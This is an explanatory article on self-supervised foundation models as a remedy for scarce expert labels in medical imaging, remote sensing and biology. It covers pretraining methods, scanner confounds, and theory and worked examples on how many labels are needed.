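# Self-supervised foundation models as a remedy for scarce labels in specialised fields: the argument and its tests

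## Scarce labels and the case for pretraining without them

A self-supervised foundation model is a machine-learning model that is first trained on a large collection of unlabelled data and then adapted, with some further training, to many different tasks. Researchers in medicine, satellite imaging, biology and other specialised fields have proposed such models because their fields collect large amounts of raw data, but experts have labelled only a small part of it with the right answers. A model that has already learned the general structure of the data should need fewer labels for each new task. It should also perform better on data from a hospital, scanner, region or season that was absent from its training data.

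A label is the answer attached to an example. For a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, the label might be a diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. For a field in a satellite image, it might be the name of the crop, and for a brain scan, the outline of a tumour. In supervised learning, the model predicts the label of each training example. The training procedure compares the prediction with the true label and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the error. Large models usually need many labelled examples before this works well.

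### Why specialised fields have few labels

Few people can grade a retinal image, though most can name the objects in an everyday photograph. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (Chia, Antaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that Moorfields, a London eye hospital, took almost 1.5 million images in 2022 alone, and that such images accumulate unlabelled during routine care and often go unused.

The most obvious reason labels are scarce is the expert time they take. For *WORD* (2021), a dataset of abdominal CT scans, an oncologist traced 16 organs slice by slice, which took 1.2 to 2.6 hours per scan. Checking and discussing the outlines with a more senior expert took another 0.4 to 1.0 hours, and the whole project ran for about 15 months. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 minutes for each organ in a CT scan, which would come to 8 to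 16 hours for 16 organs. The two figures for tracing differ about sixfold, so any general estimate of the time a medical label takes is doubtful. Lighter annotation takes less time per item but still adds up. Three physicians needed an estimated 600 hours to annotate the 12,000 brain images of *S-Chain* (2025), or three minutes an image.

Experts also disagree, so one reading is often not enough. Radiologists who volunteered to annotate *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset* (2024) first had to pass 9 of 12 training cases, and a majority vote then settled each label. For the mammograms of *MammoExpert* (2026), a panel had to resolve disagreements in 6.8% of cases, even though the radiologists agreed well overall (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted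 clinical neuroradiology* (Amiruddin, Yordanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure such disagreement. Pairs of one neuroradiologist and one trainee outlined the same brain tumours four times, a week apart, twice from scratch and twice by correcting a computer's outline. The repeats show how much annotators differ from each other and from their own earlier work. Disagreement makes each label more expensive, because several experts must look at the same case. It also limits what a test can show, because a model that differs from the reference no more than a second expert would has little room to improve its score.

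Satellite images pose another difficulty because their labels often have to be collected on the ground. *Farm-Level, In-Season Crop Identification for India* (2025) describes a surveyor travelling to a field with a growing crop, recording the location with a mobile phone and noting what is growing there. The European Union's 2022 land survey covered 200,000 points in 27 countries between March and September, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Even this very large survey has only roughly one point for every 20 square kilometres, or some 200,000 pixels in a satellite image with 10-metre pixels. Such points do not always represent the region fairly, because survey teams go where collection is practical, as *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) points out. Researchers usually test their maps on labels from the same campaigns, so the tests can have the same bias.

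Label scarcity affects rare classes most. *PLANTEUR* (2026), a test set for mapping tropical crops, had to leave out coffee and vanilla because its source, a French farm register, contained far too few examples. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) assembled 15 mapping tests from public data, but the rarest class limited the balanced training sets to between 49 and 300 labelled samples per class.

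A new season, region, instrument or disease can also require new labels. A crop survey records only one season's crops, and *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) lists transfer from one year to the next as a requirement, because many organisations in the Global South cannot afford a new survey every season. A diagnosis does not go out of date in this way, but a model trained on one hospital's scans often does worse on another's, and labels for one disease are of little use for another.

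### Pretraining, then adapting

The proposed remedy splits the work into two stages. An eye clinic might have a million unlabelled retinal photographs and 500 that a specialist has graded for diabetic retinopathy (the numbers are invented). In the first stage, pretraining, the model trains on the million photographs using a task whose answers come from the photographs themselves. For example, the training program might hide part of each image and have the model fill it in. The learning is called self-supervised because the hidden part serves as the answer, so nobody has to label anything. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes the same method for proteins, where the model predicts a few hidden amino acids from the rest of the protein.

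The clinic keeps only the encoder, since it has no need to repair photographs. The encoder is the part of the model that turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called its features (many papers say "embedding" or "representation"). If pretraining has gone well, photographs with similar medical content have similar features, even though the model was trained without any diagnoses.

In the second stage the clinic adapts the encoder with its 500 graded photographs, and it can do so in two main ways. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a simple classifier on the features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of disease:

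p = σ(w·z + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With 1,000 features, training has to set only 1,001 numbers from the 500 labels. Fine-tuning instead continues to train the encoder on the labelled photographs, so hundreds of millions of weights may change. It can fit the task more closely, but it can also overwrite useful features when labels are few. A model can sometimes do a task with no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use.

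To find out whether pretraining helped, the clinic needs a supervised baseline, a comparison model trained with labels but without the self-supervised pretraining under test. The baseline may start from random weights or from the weights of a model already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. A baseline that starts from random weights is usually easier to beat, and a large improvement over it may shrink or vanish when the comparison is with one that starts from ImageNet weights.

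The comparison also needs a score. For yes-or-no questions such as diagnosis, the usual one is the AUROC. Pick one diseased and one healthy eye at random: the AUROC is the probability that the model gives the diseased eye the higher risk. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. For outlines, Dice and IoU (intersection over union) measure the overlap between the predicted area A and the true area B:

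Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

Dice and IoU scores are not interchangeable. If two areas each cover 100 pixels and share 50, Dice is 0.5 and IoU is 0.33. Researchers usually score crop maps by mIoU, the IoU averaged over the classes, which gives a rare crop as much weight as a common one.

Label efficiency means how few labels a model needs to reach a given score. Its natural measure is the number of labels the pretrained model needs divided by the number the baseline needs for the same score. A ratio below 1 means the pretrained model needs fewer labels. If the clinic's pretrained model reaches an AUROC of 0.90 with 100 graded photographs and the baseline needs 400, the ratio is 0.25.

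### Where the idea came from

Researchers were reusing trained models before foundation models existed. For at least a decade before 2021, those in computer vision pretrained models on ImageNet's labels and then fine-tuned them for other tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, explain that the cost of labelling the pretraining data limited this approach. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) adds that everyday photographs differ from scans and tissue slides in texture, structure and context, so features learned from photographs may be poorly suited to medical images.

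Google's BERT, published in 2018, learned from unlabelled text by predicting missing words from the words around them. One pretrained model could then serve as the starting point for many language tasks. According to Bommasani and colleagues, its use became the norm in the field after 2019.

Speech recognition provided a striking demonstration that pretraining can work with few labels. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addressed the same shortage that specialised fields face. Speech recognisers needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which hardly any of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have. The model learned from about 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings. During pretraining it saw each recording with about half of the time steps masked, and for each masked step it had to pick the right sound unit from a set that included 100 wrong ones from the same recording.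 Fine-tuning then used only ten minutes of transcribed speech, in 48 short recordings. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, was 4.8% on the easier test recordings and 8.2% on the harder ones. The same kind of model without pretraining had lower error rates, 2.1% and 4.6%, but needed 960 hours of transcribed speech, more than 5,000 times as much.

The experiment had two advantages that a hospital archive may lack, which matters for anyone hoping to repeat it with scans or satellite images. First, a separate language model, trained on a large body of text, helped to choose the words, so the ten minutes of transcripts were not the system's only source of written English. For a smaller version of the recogniser, a stronger language model cut the errors from 9.1% and 15.6% to 6.9% and 12.9% without any extra transcripts. Second, the unlabelled recordings closely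 resembled the test, since both came from volunteers reading books aloud in English.

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base for others to build on. They also argued for the robustness of these models to distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Their leading example was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP and a standard network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 35 percentage points higher on sketches of the same kinds of object. However, people wrote the captions CLIP learned from, so this result was not evidence for learning from images alone.

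### The argument as four claims

Carried over to specialised fields, the argument comes to this:

1. The field has plenty of usable unlabelled data.
2. A task made from that data yields features that suit the later tasks.
3. Fewer labels are therefore needed to reach a given performance.
4. The adapted model copes better with distribution shift.

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) make all four claims in the introduction to their model RETFound. Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) make the same claims in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, which reports on the FOMO25 competition. The competition offered 60,529 unlabelled scans for pretraining and as few as 21 labelled cases for adaptation. In satellite imaging, *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for learning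 features that serve many tasks because images are abundant and pixel-by-pixel labels are costly, but it lists robustness in real use as a question still largely unanswered. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) calls pretraining once and then fine-tuning on a small labelled set the "central promise" of the approach.

The retinal and brain MRI papers' introductions support the last two claims with earlier results from everyday images and, for brain MRI, from language. In a specialised field, the argument therefore begins as an analogy, and each step in it can fail separately.

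The claim about data depends largely on the word "usable". Hospitals produce many brain scans, yet Munk and colleagues note that earlier pretraining sets for brain MRI held fewer than 10,000. Pretraining may also fail to produce good features. Brown and colleagues found that existing learned features for satellite data did not always beat hand-designed ones when labels were scarce. Even good features save no labels if publicly available ImageNet weights already supply features that are just as good.

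"Coping better" with distribution shift can mean scoring higher on the new data or losing less of the original score. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tested a pretrained model called REMEDIS against supervised baselines, first on familiar data and then on data from a new setting without any new labels. On one task, the baseline that started from ImageNet weights fell from 0.900 to 0.738 and REMEDIS from 0.926 to 0.763, so REMEDIS scored higher in the new setting but lost about as much. On another task its loss was smaller, 0.171 against 0.202. A hospital choosing between two models may care only about the higher score, but the claim that pretraining protects against shift requires a smaller loss. Bommasani and colleagues also doubted that pretraining would fix every kind of shift. A model can still rely on a coincidence in its training labels, such as a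 surgeon's pen mark beside a suspicious mole, and more unlabelled images won't necessarily prevent this.

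## How a model learns from unlabelled data

Models that learn from unlabelled images mostly use one of three training tasks. In contrastive learning, the model matches two views of the same image. In self-distillation, it predicts what a second network outputs for another view of the image. In masked reconstruction, the task from the eye clinic example, it fills in hidden parts of the image.

### Contrastive learning

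*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a widely used version of contrastive learning. The program takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, known as augmentations. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into a shorter list of numbers. For each view, the model must then pick out the other view of the same image from all the views in the batch. In a batch of 8,192 images, each view has one match and 16,382 non-matching views. After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder, because the features before the head work better for later tasks.

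Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. The usual one here is InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, with small changes of notation, the loss for one view is:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, k⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, k⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, k⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here q is the list of numbers for a view, k⁺ is the list for its match, and each k⁻ is the list for a non-matching view. The function s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sum Σ runs over all non-matching views. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to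 the correct match.

Suppose a match has a similarity of 0.9, two non-matching views have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the exponentials are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22. The match's share of the total is 6.05/9.09, or 0.665, so the loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41. Equal shares for all three would give a loss of log 3 = 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the match's share would be 0.997, leaving almost nothing to improve. But if one non-matching view had a similarity of 0.8, the match's share at that temperature would drop to 0.73, and nearly all the rest would go to that view. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the most similar non-matching views.

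The non-matching views also rule out the useless solution of giving every image the same features, because all candidates would then tie and the loss would stay at the level of guessing.

Van den Oord and colleagues also proved a link between the loss and mutual information, a measure of how much one item reveals about another. If I is the mutual information between the two matching items and N is now the number of candidates, including the match, then

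I ≥ log N − L

where L is the average loss. A low loss is possible only if the features preserve a good deal of what the two views have in common. Information that appears in only one of the views does nothing to reduce it.

However, the views may share only trivial features. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that counts of pixel intensities are enough to tell images apart. Colour distortion removes this shortcut. When they raised its strength from one eighth to full, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised model's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive learning needs stronger augmentations than supervised learning does, and the designer's choice of augmentations determines what the encoder should ignore.

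SimCLR needs many non-matching views, which makes it computationally demanding. Pham (2025) explains in *Contributions to Label-Efficient Learning in Computer Vision and Remote Sensing* that a related method, MoCo, stores features from earlier batches so that it can use smaller batches.

### Self-distillation

DINO, the best-known self-distillation method, needs no non-matching images at all. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, set up two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The program cuts two large views and several small ones from an image. The teacher receives only the large views, while the student receives all of them. Each network outputs a list of scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The scores act like votes for categories that nobody has named. Training then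 adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one view approach the teacher's for another:

H = −Σ P_t(i) log P_s(i)

P_t(i) and P_s(i) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to category i. Some of the student's views show only a small part of the image, so the student has to predict the teacher's output for most of the image from that part.

Training never adjusts the teacher directly. After each step, the program moves the teacher's weights θ_t slightly towards the student's weights θ_s:

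θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s

The constant λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training, so at first the teacher's weights move 0.4% of the way toward the student's at each step. This makes the teacher an average of many past versions of the student. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher performed better than the student throughout training, which explains how it can supply useful targets even though its weights come entirely from the student's. When they copied the student's latest weights into the teacher instead, training failed.

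The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. It can take two forms. One category may win for every image, or all categories may receive equal probability for every image. DINO counters these with two operations on the teacher's scores:

- **Centring** subtracts a running average of the scores over recent images. If the teacher gives one category a score of 5 for every image, the average for that category approaches 5 and the subtraction cancels it. Only differences between images remain.
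- **Sharpening** divides the scores by a low temperature before the softmax. Two categories with scores of 0.1 and 0 would receive probabilities of 52% and 48% at a temperature of 1. At 0.04, the value DINO starts with, they receive 92% and 8%.

Centring alone would push the output towards equal probabilities, and sharpening alone would push it towards putting all the probability on one dimension. Caron and colleagues found experimentally that using both was enough to prevent collapse. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a test without centring in which the average output grew rapidly and the features collapsed.

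Features learned this way can be quite detailed. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), object outlines taken from DINO's attention maps had an IoU of 0.459 with the true outlines, compared with 0.273 for the same type of network trained on labels.

### Masked reconstruction

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, adapted BERT's missing-word task to images. Their masked autoencoder, or MAE, divides an image into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them at random, which leaves 49. The encoder processes only these 49. A second, smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoded patches along with a placeholder for each missing patch that marks its position, and it predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden pixels:

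L = (1/|M|) Σ (x̂_i − x_i)²

M is the set of hidden pixels, |M| is their number, x_i is the true value of pixel i, and x̂_i is its predicted value. The sum runs over the pixels in M.

BERT usually hides only 15% of its input text. With images, a larger share has to be hidden because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a model could fill a small gap by extending nearby lines and textures. When He and colleagues increased the hidden share of each image to 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 54.6% to 73.5%.

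Users discard the decoder after pretraining, but its depth affects how useful the encoder's features are. The last layers of a masked autoencoder specialise in producing pixels, and if the decoder is deep enough, those layers are all in the decoder. A linear probe on the encoder's features reached 65.5% accuracy with a decoder of one block (a group of layers) and 73.5% with eight. After fine-tuning, the difference almost disappeared, at 84.8% and 84.9%, because fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to the new task.

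Some later methods still mask parts of the image but do not predict the missing pixels. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, a review, describes I-JEPA, which instead predicts the features of the hidden regions.

### How specialised fields adapt the tasks

Satellites pass over the same place repeatedly, which gives contrastive learning a natural source of matching pairs. For *Seasonal Contrast*, Mañas, Lacoste and colleagues (2021) collected about a million images, covering some 200,000 places on five dates about three months apart. Their method, SeCo, treats two images of the same place on different dates as a match. The encoder can then learn from real seasonal changes, such as snow melting on a summit, that artificial augmentations like cropping and colour distortion cannot reproduce.

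Mañas and colleagues point out that an encoder that ignores the season should work well for mapping land cover but badly for tracking deforestation. They therefore gave SeCo three projection heads on one shared encoder. The first head treats all views of a place as matches, the second separates only views that differ by artificial changes, and the third separates only views from different seasons. The shared encoder has to retain enough information for all three.

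They tested the parts separately with linear probes on land-cover classification, scored by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. With the larger of two encoders, ordinary contrastive learning on the same images scored 75.7, seasonal pairs raised this to 76.3, and the three heads raised it to 80.4. With the smaller encoder, the two steps added 2.8 and 3.4 points. Treating two seasons as a match therefore helped less than adding the heads. Opinions differ on how well the heads preserve seasonal information. *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes SeCo's features as essentially season-agnostic and suggests that they may not suit tasks such as projecting a forest's recovery from fire.

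Two sensors can also supply a pair. Radar responds mainly to the structure of a surface, while optical images record its colours, including some invisible to the eye. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models*, the model CROMA matches radar and optical images of the same place. *Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Joint SAR-optical Representation Learning* (2022) applies DINO to the same two kinds of image. The weakness of matching is that the encoder may drop details only one sensor can record, because they do not help with the match. CROMA adds a reconstruction task that encourages the encoder to keep such details, although Romero, Lv and Karimzadeh (2026) note in *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that the matching task contributes more to its performance.

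SatMAE applies masked reconstruction to satellite data, hiding patches across several dates and across groups of spectral bands, the ranges of wavelength that a satellite measures separately. The choice of what to hide matters here too, because if a patch is hidden on one date but visible a week later, the model may be able to fill it in by copying. Hiding the patch on every date means the model has to use its surroundings.

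In biology, the missing-word task carries over almost unchanged. DNA can be written as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. The program hides some of them, and the model gives each possible letter a probability. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the true letter. Random guessing gives a p of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39, while a p of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36. For single cells, the data is a table of how many RNA molecules an instrument counted for each gene, and the model estimates hidden counts from the visible ones. In both versions, a model can easily lower its loss without learning much biology. Much of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, which a model can complete by copying. In the cell data, instruments miss many molecules, so a zero may mean an inactive gene or a failed measurement, and a model can lower its loss by predicting the failures.

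### When augmentations erase the signal

Colour distortion helps with ImageNet but is a problem when the task depends on colour. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling red cars from yellow ones. *Feature Dropout* (2022) adds the examples of identifying bird species, which often differ in colour, and the time of day, which depends on brightness.

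Pathology laboratories stain tissue samples purple and pink to make cell structures visible. Kang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets*, found that the standard colour distortion produces highly unrealistic tissue images. They replaced most of it with a method that measures how colours vary across real slides and shifts each image's colours within that range. *TAP-Path* (2026), which adapts a pathology model to classify cancers, avoids strong colour changes because the stain can carry diagnostic information.

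Training that removes some colour can still produce useful features for tissue. Kang and colleagues turned some views grey at random and kept a weak colour distortion, and their features usually did better in linear probes than features learned from ImageNet labels. The effect of colour distortion can also differ between tasks on the same images. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021), it somewhat improved the classification of aurora photographs but made the features worse for clustering and other uses.

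Masked reconstruction largely avoids the problem because hiding patches already makes the task hard. MAE worked well with cropping alone, and adding colour distortion lowered its linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%.

### When reconstruction learns the wrong details

Reconstruction has a different weakness, in that it weights every hidden pixel equally. A lesion of 100 pixels takes up 0.2% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a model can miss it completely with little increase in its loss. Van den Oord and colleagues similarly pointed out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while choosing one of 1,024 categories takes only 10. A model that must account for every detail can therefore use most of its capacity on details that are irrelevant to later tasks.

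*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) tested whether learning to reconstruct small everyday photographs produces features useful for recognition. The experiment split the images into components that account for most of the variation between pixels and components that account for little. Classifiers did better with the low-variation components, but an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, learned those last. Its reconstructions looked good long before its features became useful for recognition. This result does not fully apply to masked autoencoders (MAE), because their task is harder and the choice of what to corrupt can change which features they learn. Yang and colleagues nevertheless warn that satellite models can overfit "texture noise" if reconstruction dominates their training.

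### When the features record the scanner

A hospital's scanner leaves its own pattern of contrast, colour and noise in every image. Two crops of one slide share this pattern, so the model can use it to match them when the other images in the batch come from other scanners. The model can also use the pattern to predict hidden pixels. None of the three tasks can teach the model that the pattern is irrelevant to disease.

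In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, the speaker's voice is the counterpart of the scanner. Their model had to pick out the sound that came next in a recording. A linear probe on its features could identify which of 251 people was speaking with 97.4% accuracy, though the model was not trained to identify speakers. The choice of wrong answers also affected how well a probe could identify speech sounds. Its accuracy was 57.3% when the wrong answers came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the model could no longer use the voice to find the right answer, so it had to use the speech sounds. By analogy, a hospital could draw its non-matching images from the same scanner.

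Medical models retain information about the scanner and hospital an image came from. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plotted the features that five models extracted from tissue slides, and for four of the models the slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), a simple probe on tissue features from three models identified the hospital with an AUROC of 0.978 to 0.999.

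Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shows that a probe can identify the site of a scan from a pretrained model even when pretraining did not create the signal. The study used brain scans of 546 people from six sites and a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.948 on a model pretrained on brain scans and 0.956 on the same network with random weights. The scan itself, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, gave 0.95. The signal was already in the scans, and pretraining did not remove it.

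A model's features can identify the hospital an image came from without its predictions relying on that information. When the liver fibrosis audit rescaled the tissue features so that the probe could no longer identify the hospital, performance on hospitals left out of training did not improve, and for one of the pathology models, Phikon, it fell from 0.977 to 0.929. Simulating variation during training does not always solve the problem of scanner differences either. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found that the blood-cell model DinoBloom tolerated artificial changes to the stain but still performed poorly on images from a different scanner.

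### Why the training task favours some later tasks

To compare training tasks fairly, researchers must hold the data and the encoder constant. Romero and colleagues compared MoCo, DINO and MAE using frozen encoders of the same size, all pretrained on the same million satellite images. The first two rows below use R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions explain, and the rest use mIoU on maps made with a tenth of the labels.

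| Later task | MoCo (contrastive) | DINO (self-distillation) | MAE (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass, cloud and urban heat (R²) | 0.31 | 0.20 | **0.40** |
| Crop, farmland and forest cover (R²) | 0.79 | **0.85** | 0.73 |
| Small farms (mIoU) | **0.371** | 0.349 | 0.236 |
| Burn scars (mIoU) | **0.778** | 0.746 | 0.754 |
| Marine pollution (mIoU) | 0.274 | 0.323 | **0.339** |
| Floods (mIoU) | **0.843** | 0.807 | 0.788 |

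The first two rows are what we would expect from the losses. Biomass and cloud depend closely on the values the sensor measured, which MAE must reproduce. Matching views pushes an encoder to represent the scene as a whole, and in MoCo's last layer the patches of a lake image had all become similar. This helps in estimating how much of an area is forest but can blur the details.

MAE came first on only one of the four satellite mapping tasks, although it might be expected to suit them because they require a decision for every pixel. In the FOMO25 brain-scan competition, masked reconstruction did work better for outlining tasks, while hybrid training tasks worked better for classification. The network that turns features into a map may partly explain MAE's satellite results. With a lighter one, MAE's flood score rose to 0.846, almost level with MoCo's 0.848. Rankings within the same family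 of methods can also vary between datasets. Pham compared four methods that all learn by aligning views, and MoCo scored highest on one set of aerial and satellite scenes while Barlow Twins scored highest on another.

More labels can make up for some of these differences. Romero and colleagues also fine-tuned six satellite models, including these three, to map floods. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 1.2 percentage points with a tenth of the labels and 0.4 with all of them. The six models differed in size, training data and training task, but the result suggests that the choice of pretrained model matters most to users with few labels.

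## Why learned features should reduce the number of labels needed

A model with fewer parameters to fit needs fewer labels to fit them well. Linear regression, the simplest case, estimates one weight for each of d features from n labelled examples. It works like a linear probe but predicts a quantity instead of a probability. The labels contain noise with variance σ², which comes from measurement errors and causes not captured by the features.

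Suppose the features are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1. Each estimated weight then misses its best value by an amount whose average square is about σ²/n. All d misses add to the error of the prediction, so

error ≈ σ²d/n

The error here is the mean squared error above that of the best possible weights. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives its exact value for normally distributed features, σ²d/(n − d − 1). For any other distribution, no method can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) without prior knowledge of the weights. The simple formula is therefore accurate when labels far outnumber features.

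### A worked example

If σ² is 1 and the target error is 0.05, a model that uses 1,000 raw features, such as pixel values, needs about 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 labels. If pretraining has condensed everything relevant into 10 features, the model needs only about 10/0.05 = 200 labels.

A real encoder probably loses some information that the task needs. If this loss adds 0.03 to the error, more labels can't remove that 0.03 because the features are frozen, so the error with n labels becomes 0.03 + 10/n.

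| Target error | Labels with 1,000 raw features | Labels with 10 learned features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10,000 | 143 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 500 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.031 | 32,258 | 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 0.03 | 33,333 | out of reach | none |

The saving shrinks as the target gets stricter. The two models are equally good when 1,000/n = 0.03 + 10/n, which gives n = 33,000. With more labels than that, the model using raw features is better.

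The raw-feature model in this example is a weak baseline because it has to estimate all 1,000 weights as if each might matter. If only k of p raw features matter, the best achievable error is about σ²k log(p/k)/n, up to a constant factor, according to *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024). Ignoring the constant, a model with 10 relevant features among 1,000 would need about 920 labels to reach an error of 0.05. Learned features that lose no relevant information would then reduce the number of labels needed by less than fivefold. Sparsity in the raw features helps little with images, where the relevant content is usually spread over many pixels, but it may matter for tables of measurements.

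The number of features can also overstate how many labels are needed. The eye clinic's linear probe had 1,000 features and only 500 labels, so the formula would predict failure. But a probe can use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Mourtada notes that error bounds for this method depend on how much the features vary in each direction, not directly on d. If 1,000 features vary mostly in ten directions, they can behave much like ten features. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) finds in a simplified model that the most compressed features work best when unlabelled data is abundant and labels are few.

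The lost 0.03 may simply reflect too little pretraining data. Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, analysed pretraining on m unlabelled examples followed by linear regression on n labelled ones. For large datasets, and in their standard case, the expected error is about

σ²d/n + C/m

where d is the number of independent directions in the learned features, and C depends on the data and the training task. In the worked example, a million unlabelled images would leave an error of 0.03 if C were 30,000. Ten million would leave 0.003, and the raw features would not catch up until 330,000 labels.

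However, this result assumes that features learned from unlimited unlabelled data would lose no relevant information. If the training task discards some of that information, as colour distortion can, more images will not restore it. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when the training data lacks a certain kind of diversity, contrastive learning cannot recover the data's underlying structure, however many examples it has, unless the encoder's design supplies the missing constraints.

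### Hidden classes

The example assumed that pretraining finds ten suitable features, although pretraining uses none of the task's labels. Theorists have proved that this can happen, but only by assuming some connection between the unlabelled data and those labels.

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assumed that the unlabelled data comes from hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree". A matching pair is two independent draws from one class, and a non-matching example is a draw from the whole collection. Contrastive learning is then close to classification. The model has to give an image features closer to those of one random member of its class than to those of one random outsider. A classifier can use the average features of each class instead of single random members, and for the losses in the theorem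 this can only reduce the loss. With one non-matching example per pair and unlimited unlabelled data,

L_sup ≤ (L_un − τ) / (1 − τ)

L_un is the contrastive loss, L_sup is the classification loss averaged over pairs of classes, and τ is the probability that two random draws come from the same class. A low contrastive loss therefore guarantees features that separate the classes on average, so labels are needed only to estimate the average features of each class.

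A few labels may be enough to tell classes apart using learned features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averages of the learned features from five labelled images per class distinguished pairs of classes with 90.6% accuracy, against 92.0% for averages from all the training images. With a tenth of the labels, the contrastive model beat a supervised one by almost 4 percentage points on the full 100-class task. But Arora and colleagues formed their matching pairs by drawing two images from the same class, which requires knowing the classes. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but provides little evidence about learning from an unlabelled archive.

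In practice, a matching pair is usually two crops of the same photograph, so the two images are far from independent examples of a class such as "dog". *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption that they are independent within a class by defining classes more narrowly, for example as one specific type of car. This gives the features more classes to distinguish.

### Predicting one part from another

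For reconstruction, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, split the input into a visible part X₁ and a hidden part X₂. Their example is a set of desert, forest and sea images in which the model predicts the colours from the rest of the image. They first assumed that the two parts are independent once the label is known. If someone already knows that an image shows a forest, the shapes in it reveal nothing more about its colours. The best prediction of the hidden part is then

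E[X₂ | X₁] = Σ P(y | X₁) E[X₂ | y]

where the sum runs over the labels y. In words, it is a blend of the typical colours of each class, weighted by how probable the class is. If the shapes make forest 70% likely and sea 30%, the prediction is 70% forest green and 30% sea blue. A model can only get the blend right by working out the class probabilities, and a linear layer can read them back from the blend as long as no class's typical colours are a mixture of the others'. With k classes, the error from limited labels is about σ²k/n, however complicated the relation between shapes and classes may be.

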